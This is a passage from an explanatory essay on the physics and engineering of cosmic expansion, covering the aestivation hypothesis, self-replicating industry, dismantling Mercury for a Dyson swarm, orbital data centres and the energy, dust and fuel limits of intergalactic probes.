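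Radiation left over from the Big Bang fills space at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and it gets colder as the universe expands. A joule of energy could therefore erase more bits later on. *Where are the aliens?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview with Sandberg, explains why anyone would want the extra computation. If computation produces conscious minds, then doing twice as much of it would be like living twice as long.

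| When | Background temperature | Minimum energy to erase a bit | Gain over today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 K | 3 × 10^-23 joules | none |
| In about 270 billion years | 10^-8 K | 10^-31 joules | about 300 million times |
| In about 1.4 trillion years | 2.7 × 10^-30 K | 3 × 10^-53 joules | about 10^30 times |

The temperature levels off at the value in the bottom row, and the hypothesis's often-quoted gain of 10^30 comes from that value. The practical gain would be far smaller, because at that temperature a civilization the size of a supercluster would need about 10^17 years to shed the heat from a single erased bit. In the case that Sandberg and colleagues call more realistic, the computers run at 10^-8 K, below which quantum effects cause more errors than heat does.

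In the aestivation proposal, a civilization still expands, spreading over a large volume to secure raw materials before it goes dormant. It leaves machines on guard, which might, for example, stop younger civilizations from launching their own replicating probes.

A civilization with modest goals could skip the expansion. With the full gain of 10^30, the mass of the Earth alone would eventually power about a hundred times as much computing as the entire observable universe would if converted to energy today. Sandberg and colleagues accept that such civilizations might be common but consider the strategy risky, because a more expansive neighbour could arrive while the civilization was dormant.

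Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, dispute the physics. Bennett, who helped found the theory of reversible computing, and his colleagues argue that a computer doesn't have to release its disorder into the background radiation. It can transfer the disorder to anything that isn't yet fully disordered. Each bit erased uses up one bit of order there, whatever the temperature of the sky.

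For example, heat flowing from a hot object to a cold one can drive an engine that powers the erasing and moves the disorder from the computer's memory into the cold object. This continues until both objects reach the same temperature. The number of erasures depends on how far the objects were from that state, not on the background radiation, so the civilization gains nothing by postponing the work. The universe today is full of such temperature differences, including those between hot stars and cold planets.

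Waiting becomes worthwhile only after the civilization has used up all the differences within its own matter. What remains is the difference between that matter and the sky. If the matter has temperature T_R, the sky has temperature T and C is the matter's heat capacity, the number of bits it can erase is

N = (C / (k·ln 2)) · (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

The second bracket equals 0.31 when the matter is twice as warm as the sky and 992 when it is a thousand times as warm, so a civilization that waits for the larger ratio gets about 3,200 times as many erasures as one that acts at the smaller. A civilization that uses each small difference as soon as it appears gets almost nothing more after the first round. Each drop in the sky's temperature yields an amount proportional to the square of the drop, so if the civilization acts twice as often, each drop is half as large and yields a quarter as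 much, and the total falls by half.

Even at that stage, a civilization could enclose some of today's background radiation in a large container and use it later as another store, if it could find matter for the walls. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilization has no reason to sleep until it has taken over and used up all the matter it can reach. They see the cooling of the universe as another reason to expand, since even matter that is useless as fuel can serve as insulation.

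Their criticism is convincing about the present universe, which is nowhere near exhausted. They are less sure about the far future, because their model leaves out features of the real universe, such as the thinning of radiation as space expands. They warn that these omissions could undermine both their own conclusions and those of Sandberg and colleagues. On either account, a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible starts by gathering matter on an enormous scale. The two groups disagree about whether it would then go dormant or start computing.

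### Quiet expansion

Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilizations will leave their largest decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see no point in settling the galaxy if the motives were prestige and romance. Ivliev replies that whether a project is rational depends on one's goals. An AI that didn't care about prestige or empire might still want to protect knowledge, preserve living species, observe other planets, or keep copies of itself out of reach of a disaster.

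He therefore proposes "quiet expansion", in which the civilization sends out small probes carrying archives, instruments and perhaps genetic material. The probes stay dormant for long periods, communicate rarely and use little energy. Launching one probe to each of the roughly 10,000 stars he counts within 100 light-years would take 10,000 years at one launch a year. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would have about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space near the Earth's orbit could gather in less than ten hours.

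Quiet expansion requires no large store of resources beforehand, and the probes take only a little material where they arrive. It also requires a weaker motive than Bostrom's wave does, since an agent only has to want insurance rather than all the matter it can get. Such an expansion would leave nearly every star and planet as it was.

Ivliev's argument against universal restraint also counts against his own proposal. If some civilizations will always decide to expand, some of those will probably decide to take everything they can use. If 99 civilizations send out small archives and one dismantles planets, that one ends up with most of the matter. Quiet expansion could last if expanders are so rare that they never meet, or if someone powerful enforces it. A singleton could also choose it, since no rival would take what it left behind.

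## Energy and machines in the solar system

A few small probes would need little energy, but taking over matter on the scale of Bostrom's wave would need a great deal. Nearly all the energy available in the solar system is sunlight, and less than one part in two billion of it reaches the Earth. To catch a substantial share, a civilization would need collectors with a total area much larger than any planet's, and no human workforce could build that many. The first stage of a large expansion would therefore be an automated industry that copies itself and uses the power from each new collector to build more.

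### The Kardashev scale

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilizations by the power they use. In the version most people now use, a Type I civilization commands power on the scale of a planet, Type II uses the whole output of its star, and Type III does the same with a galaxy. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, gives a formula that fills in the steps between the types:

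K = log₁₀(W)/10 − 0.6

Here W is power in watts. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, which gives an index of 0.73, and the Sun's full output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts gives 2.06. Each whole step on the index multiplies the power by ten billion, so humanity would have to double its energy use 44 times to match the Sun. At 2% growth a year, this would take about 1,500 years.

Heat would force much of this growth to happen off the Earth quite early. Type I corresponds to 10^16 watts, nine doublings from today's power use. If people released that much heat at the Earth's surface, for instance from nuclear power, it would equal about 8% of the sunlight the planet absorbs and warm the Earth by roughly 5°C, before melting ice and other feedbacks added more.

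### Factories that build factories

In 1980 NASA had a design for a lunar factory that would copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) cite it in *Eternity in six hours* to support their view that scale alone is no obstacle to a civilization with automated industry. They also describe a probe that Robert Freitas designed the same year, based partly on NASA's factory. Its self-copying part would weigh 500 tons and would take 500 years to make a copy, mostly because it would gather fusion fuel slowly.

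The time factories take to copy themselves matters much more than their total starting mass. If factories weighing 500 tons in total doubled in number 49 times, they would weigh nearly a thousandth as much as Mercury. This would take 24,500 years at 500 years per doubling, but 49 years at one year per doubling. Starting with a thousand times as much equipment would save only ten doublings.

The factory would also have to make practically all of its own parts, a property engineers call closure. Suppose it could make everything except one millionth of its mass, perhaps its most advanced computer chips. Imports could supply these parts for the first few copies, but not for an industry that dismantles planets. After those 49 doublings, the missing parts would add up to about 280 billion tons, nearly three times the material that people now extract from the Earth in a year.

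Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University, considers self-replication a near-term capability that may arrive before starships. He argues that the Moon would be an ideal manufacturing base, and that nuclear reactors similar to Britain's early Magnox type could feasibly be built from lunar materials. He also thinks solar cells dominate in space for historical reasons rather than because they are the most efficient choice. One alternative is to concentrate sunlight on a metal surface until it gives off electrons. Such a generator might also help with closure, since it needs no semiconductor cells.

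Nobody has built a machine that can make a complete copy of itself from raw rock. Armstrong and Sandberg point to living things as proof that self-copying is physically possible. An acorn, they note, is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for making more acorns. But an oak tree has air, water and soil to draw on, and Mercury has no soil and hardly any air. Armstrong and Sandberg expect humans to have self-replicators and artificial intelligence "over the next few millennia", and the short construction times in their paper apply only after someone has built a self-replicator that works there.

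### Taking Mercury apart

A Dyson swarm, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, is a large number of separate collectors orbiting a star and capturing much of its light. The collectors can be much flimsier than the solid shell often shown in science fiction, because each follows its own orbit and no large structure has to hold together. In the lightest design that Armstrong and Sandberg consider, large thin mirrors focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. The collectors would sometimes shade each other, and they would need small course corrections to avoid collisions.

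Mercury is a convenient source of material because it is rich in metal and close to the Sun. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance would have an area of 4.2 × 10^22 square metres. Half of the planet's mass spread over that area would come to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They assume that collectors are one-third efficient, that a tenth of the energy goes into throwing material off the planet, that half of this material is suitable for collectors, and that turning it into collectors in the right orbit takes five years. The first square kilometre then produces the following:

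| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Sunlight at Mercury's distance | 9 billion watts |
| Useful power, at one-third efficiency | 3 billion watts |
| Power for lifting, at one-tenth of that | 300 million watts |
| Material lifted, at 9 million joules per kilogram | 33 kilograms a second |
| Material lifted in five years | 5.3 million tonnes |
| Half of it, as collectors | About 670 square kilometres |

Each square kilometre of collectors supplies enough energy to build about 670 more in five years. Counting in whole five-year cycles, one square kilometre grows to 9 × 10^16 after six cycles, about twice the area of the full swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

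Counting in whole cycles is slightly too optimistic, because material lifted late in one cycle does not become a working collector until late in the next. Later cycles therefore multiply the collector area by less, eventually by about 140. The same assumptions give anything from just under 30 years to about 35, depending on how one treats this lag. Armstrong and Sandberg say that the details do not matter much, and they are mostly right, since the job would take about 42 years even if each cycle multiplied the area by only 100.

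The calculation assumes that there are always enough machines to use the energy. By these figures, a collector gathers enough energy to build another in less than three days, so energy is almost never the constraint. The diggers, launchers and factories would have to multiply as fast as the collectors. In the last four years they would lift an average of 2.6 × 10^15 kilograms a second, several hundred million times the rate at which people now extract material from the Earth.

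### Heat on the surface of Mercury

Armstrong and Sandberg mention that it might be hard to cool Mercury's core during the work, but they don't estimate how hot the planet would get. The rough estimates below are calculated from their figures and are not published findings.

Lifting all of Mercury against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. If lifting uses a tenth of the energy, the other nine-tenths comes to 1.6 × 10^31 joules, which goes into breaking chemical bonds, processing material and plain inefficiency. Nearly all of it ends up as heat. If the machines release it at the surface over four years, each square metre has to get rid of about 1.7 billion watts. In a vacuum, a surface can lose heat only by radiating it, and its temperature T follows from

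F = σT⁴

where F is the power per square metre and σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. The answer is about 13,000 K, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. The machines, and the ground under them, would vaporize.

F rises with the fourth power of the temperature, so a cooler surface makes the work much slower. At 1,000 K, which is below the melting point of rock but too hot for most machinery, Mercury could radiate only 57,000 watts from each square metre, and getting rid of the heat would take about 120,000 years. A faster doubling time in the feedback loop would bring the machines to the limit sooner, but it would not make the planet cool any faster.

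There are two good ways to reduce the problem. The first is to use much less material. Armstrong and Sandberg think the collectors would most likely be film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of struts. Without the struts, enough iron film for the whole swarm would weigh 3.3 × 10^20 kilograms, a thousandth of Mercury's mass. Sunlight would push on this film with about a fifth of the force of the Sun's gravity, so the film could still stay in orbit. The swarm would also grow much faster. Each five-year cycle would multiply its area by more than 300,000, and three cycles would almost complete it.

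The other is to process the material somewhere else. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a present-day version of the project in which a mine on Mercury launches raw material to a factory in orbit. Only digging and launching would then heat the planet. The last row of the table includes only the heat from launching, on the assumption that launchers waste a tenth of the energy they use.

| | Whole planet | Thin film |
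|---|---|---|
| Mass lifted | 3.3 × 10^23 kg | 3.3 × 10^20 kg |
| Surface temperature, if all the heat is released there in four years | 13,000 K | 2,700 K |
| Time needed at 1,000 K, with all the heat released there | 120,000 years | 200 years |
| Time needed at 1,000 K, with only launch losses released there | 1,500 years | 2.5 years |

Using thin film would not be enough to keep to the schedule, because a temperature of 2,700 K would still melt both rock and iron. If the processing were also done in orbit, the work could be finished within a few years. Struts and unusable rock might multiply the mass several times, and the work would take proportionally longer. Radiators standing above the surface would shorten it, and hot rock would carry some heat away as it left.

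The claim that machines could dismantle Mercury in 31 years is probably wrong unless nearly all the processing happens away from the planet, but they may still be able to build a Dyson swarm within a human lifetime. The swarm is what matters for expansion into space, and it need not be complete. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that launching probes to every galaxy they count as reachable would take at most about six hours of a complete swarm's output. A swarm one-hundredth of the size would need less than a month.

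### How fast automated industry could grow

The Mercury schedule implies that the swarm's area doubles every six to eight months. No industry has grown that fast for decades, but every industry so far has needed workers. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. At present, extra factories are of little use without people to staff them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also build their own workers, the economy could reinvest far more.

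Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses 2017 American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates the highest rate at which all the industries could expand together, using a method that von Neumann devised. At that rate, output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years if he includes construction delays. This growth requires no new technology beyond the AI itself. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the doubling time, because they are a small part of total output. If people kept half of the output for themselves, it would still double every 20 months.

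Growing from one square kilometre of collectors to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings. That would be 55 years at Binder's rate of one doubling a year, or 110 years if each doubling took two years. This again suggests that the exact growth rate matters little on the timescale of expansion into space. But Binder's tables describe industries that have rich ores, running water and air to cool their machines. Nobody has comparable data for Mercury or the Moon, and a factory there might take much longer to copy itself.

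Production on Earth also starts from a low base. Binder expects total production to take several years to double, with electricity taking about four years to double the first time and two the second. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, twice the annualized rate of six months earlier, but most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, a mature industry, doubles only about every eight years.

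Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots became good enough at the end of 2027 to do most manual work. New factories would take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. The scarcest components would be reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, and current supplies would cap production at about 500,000 humanoids a year. They consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume that people run the factories and mostly leave out robots building robots, which is the feedback behind Binder's result. The two estimates are compatible because theirs covers the build-up and Binder's covers the growth that might follow it.

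Both depend on machines that can do physical work as well as people can. Ellery doubts that language models are likely to lead to such machines, because the models have no experience of sensing and moving through the physical world. Binder replies in effect that they are already gaining some, since language models now steer robot arms and drones, and similar training methods have produced robots that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. These tasks are much simpler than running an unattended mine, and Binder says that present systems are not close to doing all human work.

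People might also refuse to let such an economy grow. Binder thinks a ban would be hard to maintain, because any country that allowed the robots would be vastly richer within a few years. This is the selection argument for expansion again, and it has the same weakness, since a singleton could enforce a ban. Without a ban, an economy whose energy use doubled every year would reach Type I in nine years, and the heat would then be a strong reason to move into space.

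### Data centres in orbit

Companies are already planning large solar-powered structures in space, though for computing rather than expansion. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), the main argument for building them there is cheaper energy, because solar panels in the right orbits receive stronger and steadier sunlight than panels on the ground.

Very little of this hardware exists. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a spacecraft carrying one Nvidia H100, a chip used in ordinary data centres. On 1 October 2026 Google launched a satellite the size of a refrigerator with four of its own AI chips. WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) reports that the chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time because of the heat. The satellite's solar panels supply about one kilowatt, roughly what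 a toaster uses, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. At the end of the month Beals (2026) announced in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* that an AI model on board had answered its first query.

The plans are many orders of magnitude larger. Google intends to launch two more test satellites in 2027 and imagines clusters of 81. It does not expect the clusters to be economical until around 2035, and only if launch costs fall from at least $1,500 per kilogram to about $200. SpaceX's Starmind project, which the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved on 25 November 2026, would put up to a million satellites in orbit. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports that the company expects to begin deployment as early as 2028.

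The approval is weak evidence that the satellites will ever fly. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, lists the deadlines: one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. If SpaceX met only the minimum at each deadline, it would have to launch about 365 satellites a day between 2035 and 2038. Amazon, a competitor, called the project a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). NSDPI's *Evaluating Space Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from the University of Virginia, finds that orbital data centres will cost more than those on the ground in the near term. It adds that governments may want them anyway for military reasons, and that China is making its own computing constellation part of its military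 strategy.

Heat limits these satellites for the same reason it limits work on Mercury. A vacuum carries no heat away by contact, so all of it has to leave as radiation. Smith writes that the satellites need no water for cooling because space is so cold, but the cold does not remove this limit. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, reports that the planned satellite would have up to 250 kilowatts of peak power and 110 square metres of radiators. If the radiators gave off heat from both sides, they would have to run at about 100°C at full power.

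SpaceX told the FCC that its orbital data centers would be a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (FCC, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). A million satellites at 250 kilowatts each would supply 250 billion watts, raising humanity's Kardashev index by about 0.0005. That power would have to double 50 times to match the Sun's. Because the satellites would come from factories on Earth, each doubling would require twice as many rocket launches until satellites could be made from material already in space.

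## Travel to other stars and galaxies

A complete Dyson swarm would supply far more energy than a civilization needs to send craft to other stars, but the craft would still have to cover great distances. The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light-years away, and the Voyager 1 spacecraft, at about 17 kilometres a second, would take 75,000 years to travel that far. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, and its nearest large neighbour, the Andromeda galaxy, is 2.5 million light-years away.

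### Filling the Milky Way

A self-replicating probe stops at a star, builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, so 38 doublings would produce a probe for each. At 500 years per copy, the figure for Freitas's 1980 design, this would take 19,000 years, but in that time even light crosses less than a fifth of the galaxy. The number of probes is therefore not the constraint. What matters is how fast the edge of the settled region moves outward:

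edge speed = D / (D/v + s)

Here D is the length of a typical hop, v is the speed of the craft and s is the duration of each stop. The last column of the table assumes hops of 10 light-years and stops of 500 years.

| Speed of craft | To the nearest star | To Andromeda | Across the Milky Way, non-stop | Across the Milky Way, with stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of light speed | 420 years | 250 million years | 10 million years | 15 million years |
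| 10% | 42 years | 25 million years | 1 million years | 6 million years |
| 50% | 8 years | 5 million years | 200,000 years | 5.2 million years |

Above about 10% of light speed, faster craft hardly help, because the stops take up most of the time.

Published estimates can be much longer. Armstrong and Sandberg quote a range of 50 million to one billion years from a 1981 paper by Newman and Sagan. Even a billion years is only a tenth of the galaxy's age. With 10-light-year hops at 1% of light speed, the two figures imply stops of 4,000 and 99,000 years. Stops that long make little sense for a machine instructed to copy itself and leave, though they might suit a population that moves on only when its star becomes crowded.

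Armstrong and Sandberg would have probes skip most of the intermediate stops. A single swarm could launch probes at every star almost simultaneously, so filling the galaxy would take little longer than the longest flight, about a million years at 10% of light speed. Ord puts the speed needed to escape the galaxy from Earth's position at about 0.2% of light speed, so a civilization with slower craft might be confined to the Milky Way.

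### A 30-gram replicator and its brakes

For journeys between galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg distinguish the replicator, which has to arrive and copy itself, from the probe, which is the replicator plus everything needed to slow it down at its destination. They assume the replicator has a mass of 30 grams. Memory would take up little of this, since they cite an estimate that three grams of DNA could store all the data in the human world. The smallest acorns weigh a gram and can grow into trees, but a replicator would probably land on an asteroid, where it would have to move about, set up solar collectors and extract materials from rock. Nobody has designed such a machine. Armstrong and Sandberg call their guess of 30 grams not unreasonable, and they keep Freitas's 500 tonnes as an upper limit.

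Launchers at home can provide the speed, so the probe needs fuel only for braking. The relativistic rocket equation gives the amount:

Δv = c · tanh[(u/c) · ln(m₀/m₁)]

Δv is the change in speed, m₀ is the mass before braking, m₁ is the mass left afterwards, and u is the speed of the exhaust. The function tanh never exceeds 1, which keeps Δv below the speed of light. The exhaust speed depends on η, the fraction of the fuel's mass that the engine turns into energy:

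u/c = √(2η − η²)

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that nuclear fusion converts 0.36% of the fuel's mass into energy (η), which gives an exhaust speed (u) of 8.4% of light speed. Stopping from 80% of light speed requires (u/c)·ln(m₀/m₁) to be 1.1, where m₀ is the probe's starting mass and m₁ is the mass of the replicator. So ln(m₀/m₁) is 13, and the probe has to start about 450,000 times as heavy as the replicator. A 30-gram replicator therefore needs a probe of 13.6 tonnes, which they round up to 15.

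| Engine | Mass turned into energy | Exhaust speed | Launch speed | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 0.079% | 4.0% of c | 50% of c | 35 tonnes | 116 million |
| Nuclear fusion | 0.36% | 8.4% of c | 80% of c | 15 tonnes | 762 million |
| Antimatter | 17.6% | 57% of c | 99% of c | 5 kg | 4.13 billion |

A probe's mass rises exponentially with the speed it must lose, so each engine has a practical speed limit. A fusion probe that had to stop from 99% of light speed would weigh more than a billion tonnes.

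Each galaxy count is the volume of space a probe could reach by coasting in an expanding universe, multiplied by the density of bright galaxies. Ord uses a higher density that includes fainter galaxies, which would roughly double the counts.

### The six-hour calculation

The title of Armstrong and Sandberg's paper, *Eternity in six hours*, refers to the fusion probes. The energy needed to launch a mass m at speed v is (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 80% of light speed, γ is 1.67. The calculation then goes as follows:

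| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Energy of one 15-tonne probe | 9 × 10^20 joules |
| Probes, at two for each of 762 million galaxies | 1.52 billion |
| Energy of all the probes | 1.37 × 10^30 joules |
| Energy used, if launchers are 50% efficient | 2.7 × 10^30 joules |
| Swarm's output, at a third of the Sun's power | 1.27 × 10^26 watts |
| Time | 21,600 seconds, or 6 hours |

The fission probes would take half an hour and the antimatter probes 2.3 hours. The antimatter figure implicitly assumes that factories turn half of the energy they use into antimatter. Physicists today convert much less than a millionth. At a millionth, making the fuel would use the swarm's whole output for about 18 years, which is still a very short time on a cosmic scale.

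The replicator's mass matters more than anything else in the calculation, because the energy is proportional to it:

| Mass of replicator | Time for the fusion probes |
|---|---|
| 30 grams | 6 hours |
| 10 kilograms | 83 days |
| 1 tonne | 23 years |
| 500 tonnes | 11,400 years |

With 500-tonne replicators, each fusion probe would weigh 250 million tonnes, and the probes together would weigh slightly more than the thin-film swarm that launched them. Fission would be impossible on this scale because the probes would need more than 10,000 times as much uranium as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate Mercury contains.

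Even a delay of 11,400 years would shrink the reachable universe by only about two parts in a million. Armstrong and Sandberg think the civilization could reduce the energy needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000 if it aimed at clusters of galaxies and spread out from there. Settling the Milky Way would take much less energy, because slower craft need less fuel to stop. By the same equations, launching a 500-tonne replicator with a fusion engine to every star in the galaxy at 10% of light speed would take about five weeks of the swarm's output.

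So the conclusion that energy is no obstacle holds up well, even if the assumed mass of the replicator is millions of times too low. The craft are a greater difficulty.

### Dust

At 99% of light speed, a grain of dust a hundredth of a millimetre across hits with about 800,000 joules, which Armstrong and Sandberg compare to a grenade. They assume that a probe survives anything smaller and is destroyed by anything larger. The number of probes needed for one to arrive, on average, is then

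R = exp(d·A·ρ)

where d is the distance, A is the area the probe presents to the dust, and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit volume. They assume an area of one square centimetre and get 30.7 for the most distant galaxies. The paper prints the distance as 4.09 megaparsecs, but this must be a misprint for gigaparsecs (one gigaparsec is 3.26 billion light-years). With gigaparsecs, the printed figures give an exponent of 3.5, close to the 3.4 that yields 30.7. With megaparsecs, the exponent would be a thousand times smaller and nearly every probe would arrive.

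Armstrong and Sandberg would send 40 antimatter probes to each galaxy "to guarantee that one arrives", but 40 would not guarantee an arrival at the most distant galaxies. If each probe has a 1 in 30.7 chance of arriving, there is a 27% chance of losing all 40. Raising the chance that at least one arrives to 99% would take about 140 probes.

They consider dust one of the two weakest parts of their design, and warn that ten times as much dust would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group. Their own formula implies a less severe limit. With ten times as much dust, each of the most distant galaxies would require about 700 trillion probes, which is hopeless, but 40 probes would still be enough for a galaxy a tenth as far away. That distance is 1.3 billion light-years, far outside the Local Group, and the sphere inside it contains about 4 million of the galaxies they count.

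The assumed area is a more serious problem. Armstrong and Sandberg say the probe could pack itself tightly while coasting and unfold to brake. A 5-kilogram probe might do this, but a fusion probe weighs 15 tonnes. If it were packed to the density of water with a front of one square centimetre, it would be 150 kilometres long. With a more plausible front of one square metre, it would sustain about 3,000 grenade-sized impacts on the way to the most distant galaxies in its range. Fusion probes would therefore need shields. One idea in the paper is to fly a light, disposable shield ahead of the craft to strip electrons from incoming particles, so that a magnetic field could deflect the particles.

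Armstrong and Sandberg concede that launching directly from the Sun may not work, because dust is thicker inside galaxies. They suggest staging points roughly 10,000 light-years (a few kiloparsecs) away from the Milky Way. This would add almost nothing to the travel time, but the builders would need another large power source there.

### Engines and fuel after a billion years

The other weakness Armstrong and Sandberg point out is engine efficiency. They assume that a fission engine extracts 90% of the energy in its fuel, while current reactor designs could reach a little over 50%. Because the rocket equation is exponential, an efficiency of 50% would raise the mass of a fission probe from 31 tonnes to about 3,500 tonnes. The launches would then take two days of the swarm's output instead of half an hour. At 10% efficiency, the probes together would outweigh the Earth.

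The rocket equation poses another problem for the 30-gram replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the engine consumes its own structure as reaction mass, so it has to keep working while it shrinks almost to nothing. When a fission probe is down to its last kilogram, it is still moving at 14% of light speed. A bare sphere of uranium-235 has to weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, and even the most favourable arrangements need nearly a kilogram. The engine would therefore fail long before the probe stopped. Another kind of brake, such as a magnetic sail, which pushes against the magnetic field of the target galaxy, could slow the probe the rest of the way. Alternatively, the replicator could be heavier, which the energy budget allows.

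The fuel also has to last. Armstrong and Sandberg base their fusion figure on deuterium and tritium, but half of any stock of tritium decays in about 12 years. Deuterium and helium-3 would be a good substitute because both are stable and release about as much energy per kilogram. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years. A probe launched at half the speed of light toward a galaxy 2 billion light-years away would fly for more than 4 billion years and arrive with at most about 3% of its uranium. Thorium lasts much longer, but the probe would have to convert it into usable fuel before braking.

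Most flights to the edge of the reachable universe would take even longer. Ord calculates that a civilization expanding at a constant fraction of light speed would need 30 billion years to get to half of the galaxies it could ever reach, and 100 billion to get to 99% of them. Stars would still be burning when the craft arrived, but the craft would be older than the universe is today. Time would pass more slowly on board, but only by a factor of 1.67 at 80% of light speed.

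Radiation would damage the craft throughout the flight. Ordinary matter in the universe averages about one hydrogen atom per four cubic metres. By a rough estimate, flying through this gas at 80% of light speed for a billion years would expose an unshielded replicator to tens of billions of gray, while about ten gray kills a person. Much of intergalactic space is emptier than average, so the dose might be several times lower. Putting the fuel in front would block most of the radiation, since 15 tonnes of fuel per square metre of frontal area gives as much protection as 15 metres of water.

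Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a craft inert enough to survive a trip between stars could probably survive a trip between galaxies. The argument is reasonable for stable materials such as diamond, but not for fuel that decays or damage that accumulates. Ord mentions self-repair and redundancy as possible strategies, and he expects that surviving even millions of years would require very impressive engineering.

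### The launcher

Armstrong and Sandberg leave the launcher mostly undesigned. They suggest coilguns, which pull a craft along a track with magnets, and assume an efficiency of 50%. The length of the track depends on the acceleration a:

L = (γ − 1)c²/a

A craft accelerating at a million metres per second squared, about 100,000 times the Earth's gravity, would need a track 6 × 10^10 metres long to reach 80% of light speed. That is roughly Mercury's distance from the Sun. If the craft could withstand only a hundredth of that acceleration, the track would reach past the orbit of Neptune.

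Each launch would take 400 seconds. To send off 1.52 billion probes in six hours, the launchers would have to accelerate about 28 million at any one time. At 50% efficiency, each launch would also produce as much waste heat as the energy it gives the probe, equivalent to 3.6 tonnes of TNT in every metre of track. If each metre had 100 square metres of radiators at 1,000 K, the track would need 44 minutes to cool between launches, so a thousand tracks would take about 130 years to launch all the probes.

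The six hours is therefore a measure of the energy needed, and the launches themselves would take much longer. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that lasers or particle beams could push the craft without a track, but either would have to stay focused on a target that quickly moves very far away. None of this makes the launches impossible, and even if they took 130 years, or 130,000, almost all of the reachable universe would remain within reach.

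### How long a civilization could wait

Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, travel is limited to the reachable universe, whose edge is 16.5 billion light-years away. That comoving radius is shrinking by about one light-year a year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the fraction of the volume lost each year is 3 divided by 16.5 billion, which gives Ord's figure of about one part in 5 billion.

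Waiting puts thousands of stars out of reach every second, but they are a tiny fraction of the total. The reachable universe takes 50 million years to shrink by 1%, and a delay of 10 billion years would lose about 80% of it. Ord says a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the craft faster by even one part in 5 billion, or improves the chance of a successful launch by the same amount.

Fusion probes at 80% of light speed can reach 6.6 times as many galaxies as fission probes at 50%. Delaying launch reduces the number of reachable galaxies by a similar proportion at both speeds. A civilization with only fission engines would therefore reach more galaxies by waiting for fusion, even if fusion took 10 billion years to develop. Competitors could change this.

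A civilization would also reach farther by stopping on the way. The expansion of space slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes, but a craft that stops to refuel can return to full speed. According to Ord, a craft that maintains a constant fraction of light speed can travel the same fraction of the distance that light can reach.

| Speed | Reach when coasting all the way | Reach when keeping up speed |
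|---|---|---|
| 50% of c | 4.0 billion light-years | 8.3 billion light-years |
| 80% of c | 7.6 billion light-years | 13.2 billion light-years |
| 99% of c | 13.3 billion light-years | 16.3 billion light-years |

The coasting distances come from Armstrong and Sandberg, who used slightly different values for the expansion of the universe. At 80% of light speed, maintaining speed instead of coasting increases the reachable volume, and so the number of galaxies, about fivefold.

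Shorter flights would also solve several of the engineering problems. Galaxies are typically millions of light-years apart, so each craft would have to last for millions of years rather than billions. Uranium on board would remain usable, and dust would destroy fewer craft. But the civilization would depend on thousands of generations of probes, instead of the two or three in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, and each generation would have to copy its instructions correctly.

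The expansion of the universe could instead slow the probe down. Armstrong and Sandberg consider a one-kilogram probe with no main rocket, which leaves at 99% of light speed and coasts until it has lost nearly all its speed relative to its destination. Launching these probes would take only 24 minutes of the swarm's output, but a probe would need infinite time to arrive with no speed at all.

### If dark energy is fading

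All these limits are based on the assumption that dark energy stays constant. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, has produced much of the recent evidence that it may not. Because of sound waves in the early universe, galaxies are slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart. By measuring how large this distance appears at different times in the past, DESI's astronomers can work out how fast the universe was expanding.

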